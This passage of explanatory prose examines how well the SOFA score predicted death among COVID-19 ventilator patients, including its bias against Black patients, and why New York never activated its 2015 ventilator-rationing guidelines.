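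SOFA also predicted death poorly among COVID-19 patients who needed ventilators. Raschke and colleagues (2021) tested it on 675 such patients with pneumonia, measuring how often the score was worse for a patient who died than for one who survived. The result was 59 per cent for SOFA and 66 per cent for age alone, where 50 per cent is no better than chance. Other researchers found that SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of dying, which would have unfairly moved some of them down the priority list.

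A small difference in SOFA scores is weak grounds for deciding who gets a ventilator. The problem is the score used to rank patients within the crisis regime, so it would remain if hospitals used that score all year round. Age would predict deaths slightly better than SOFA, but using it would raise the question of whether hospitals may rank people by age at all.

The switch from normal to crisis rules can also come too late or not at all. New York published detailed guidelines for allocating ventilators in 2015 and was one of the worst-hit states in the spring of 2020, but it never put the guidelines into force. Officials have a reason to wait, because declaring a crisis means admitting that some patients will get worse care. If they wait too long, doctors must ration without an agreed rule or the legal protection that a declaration would have given them.
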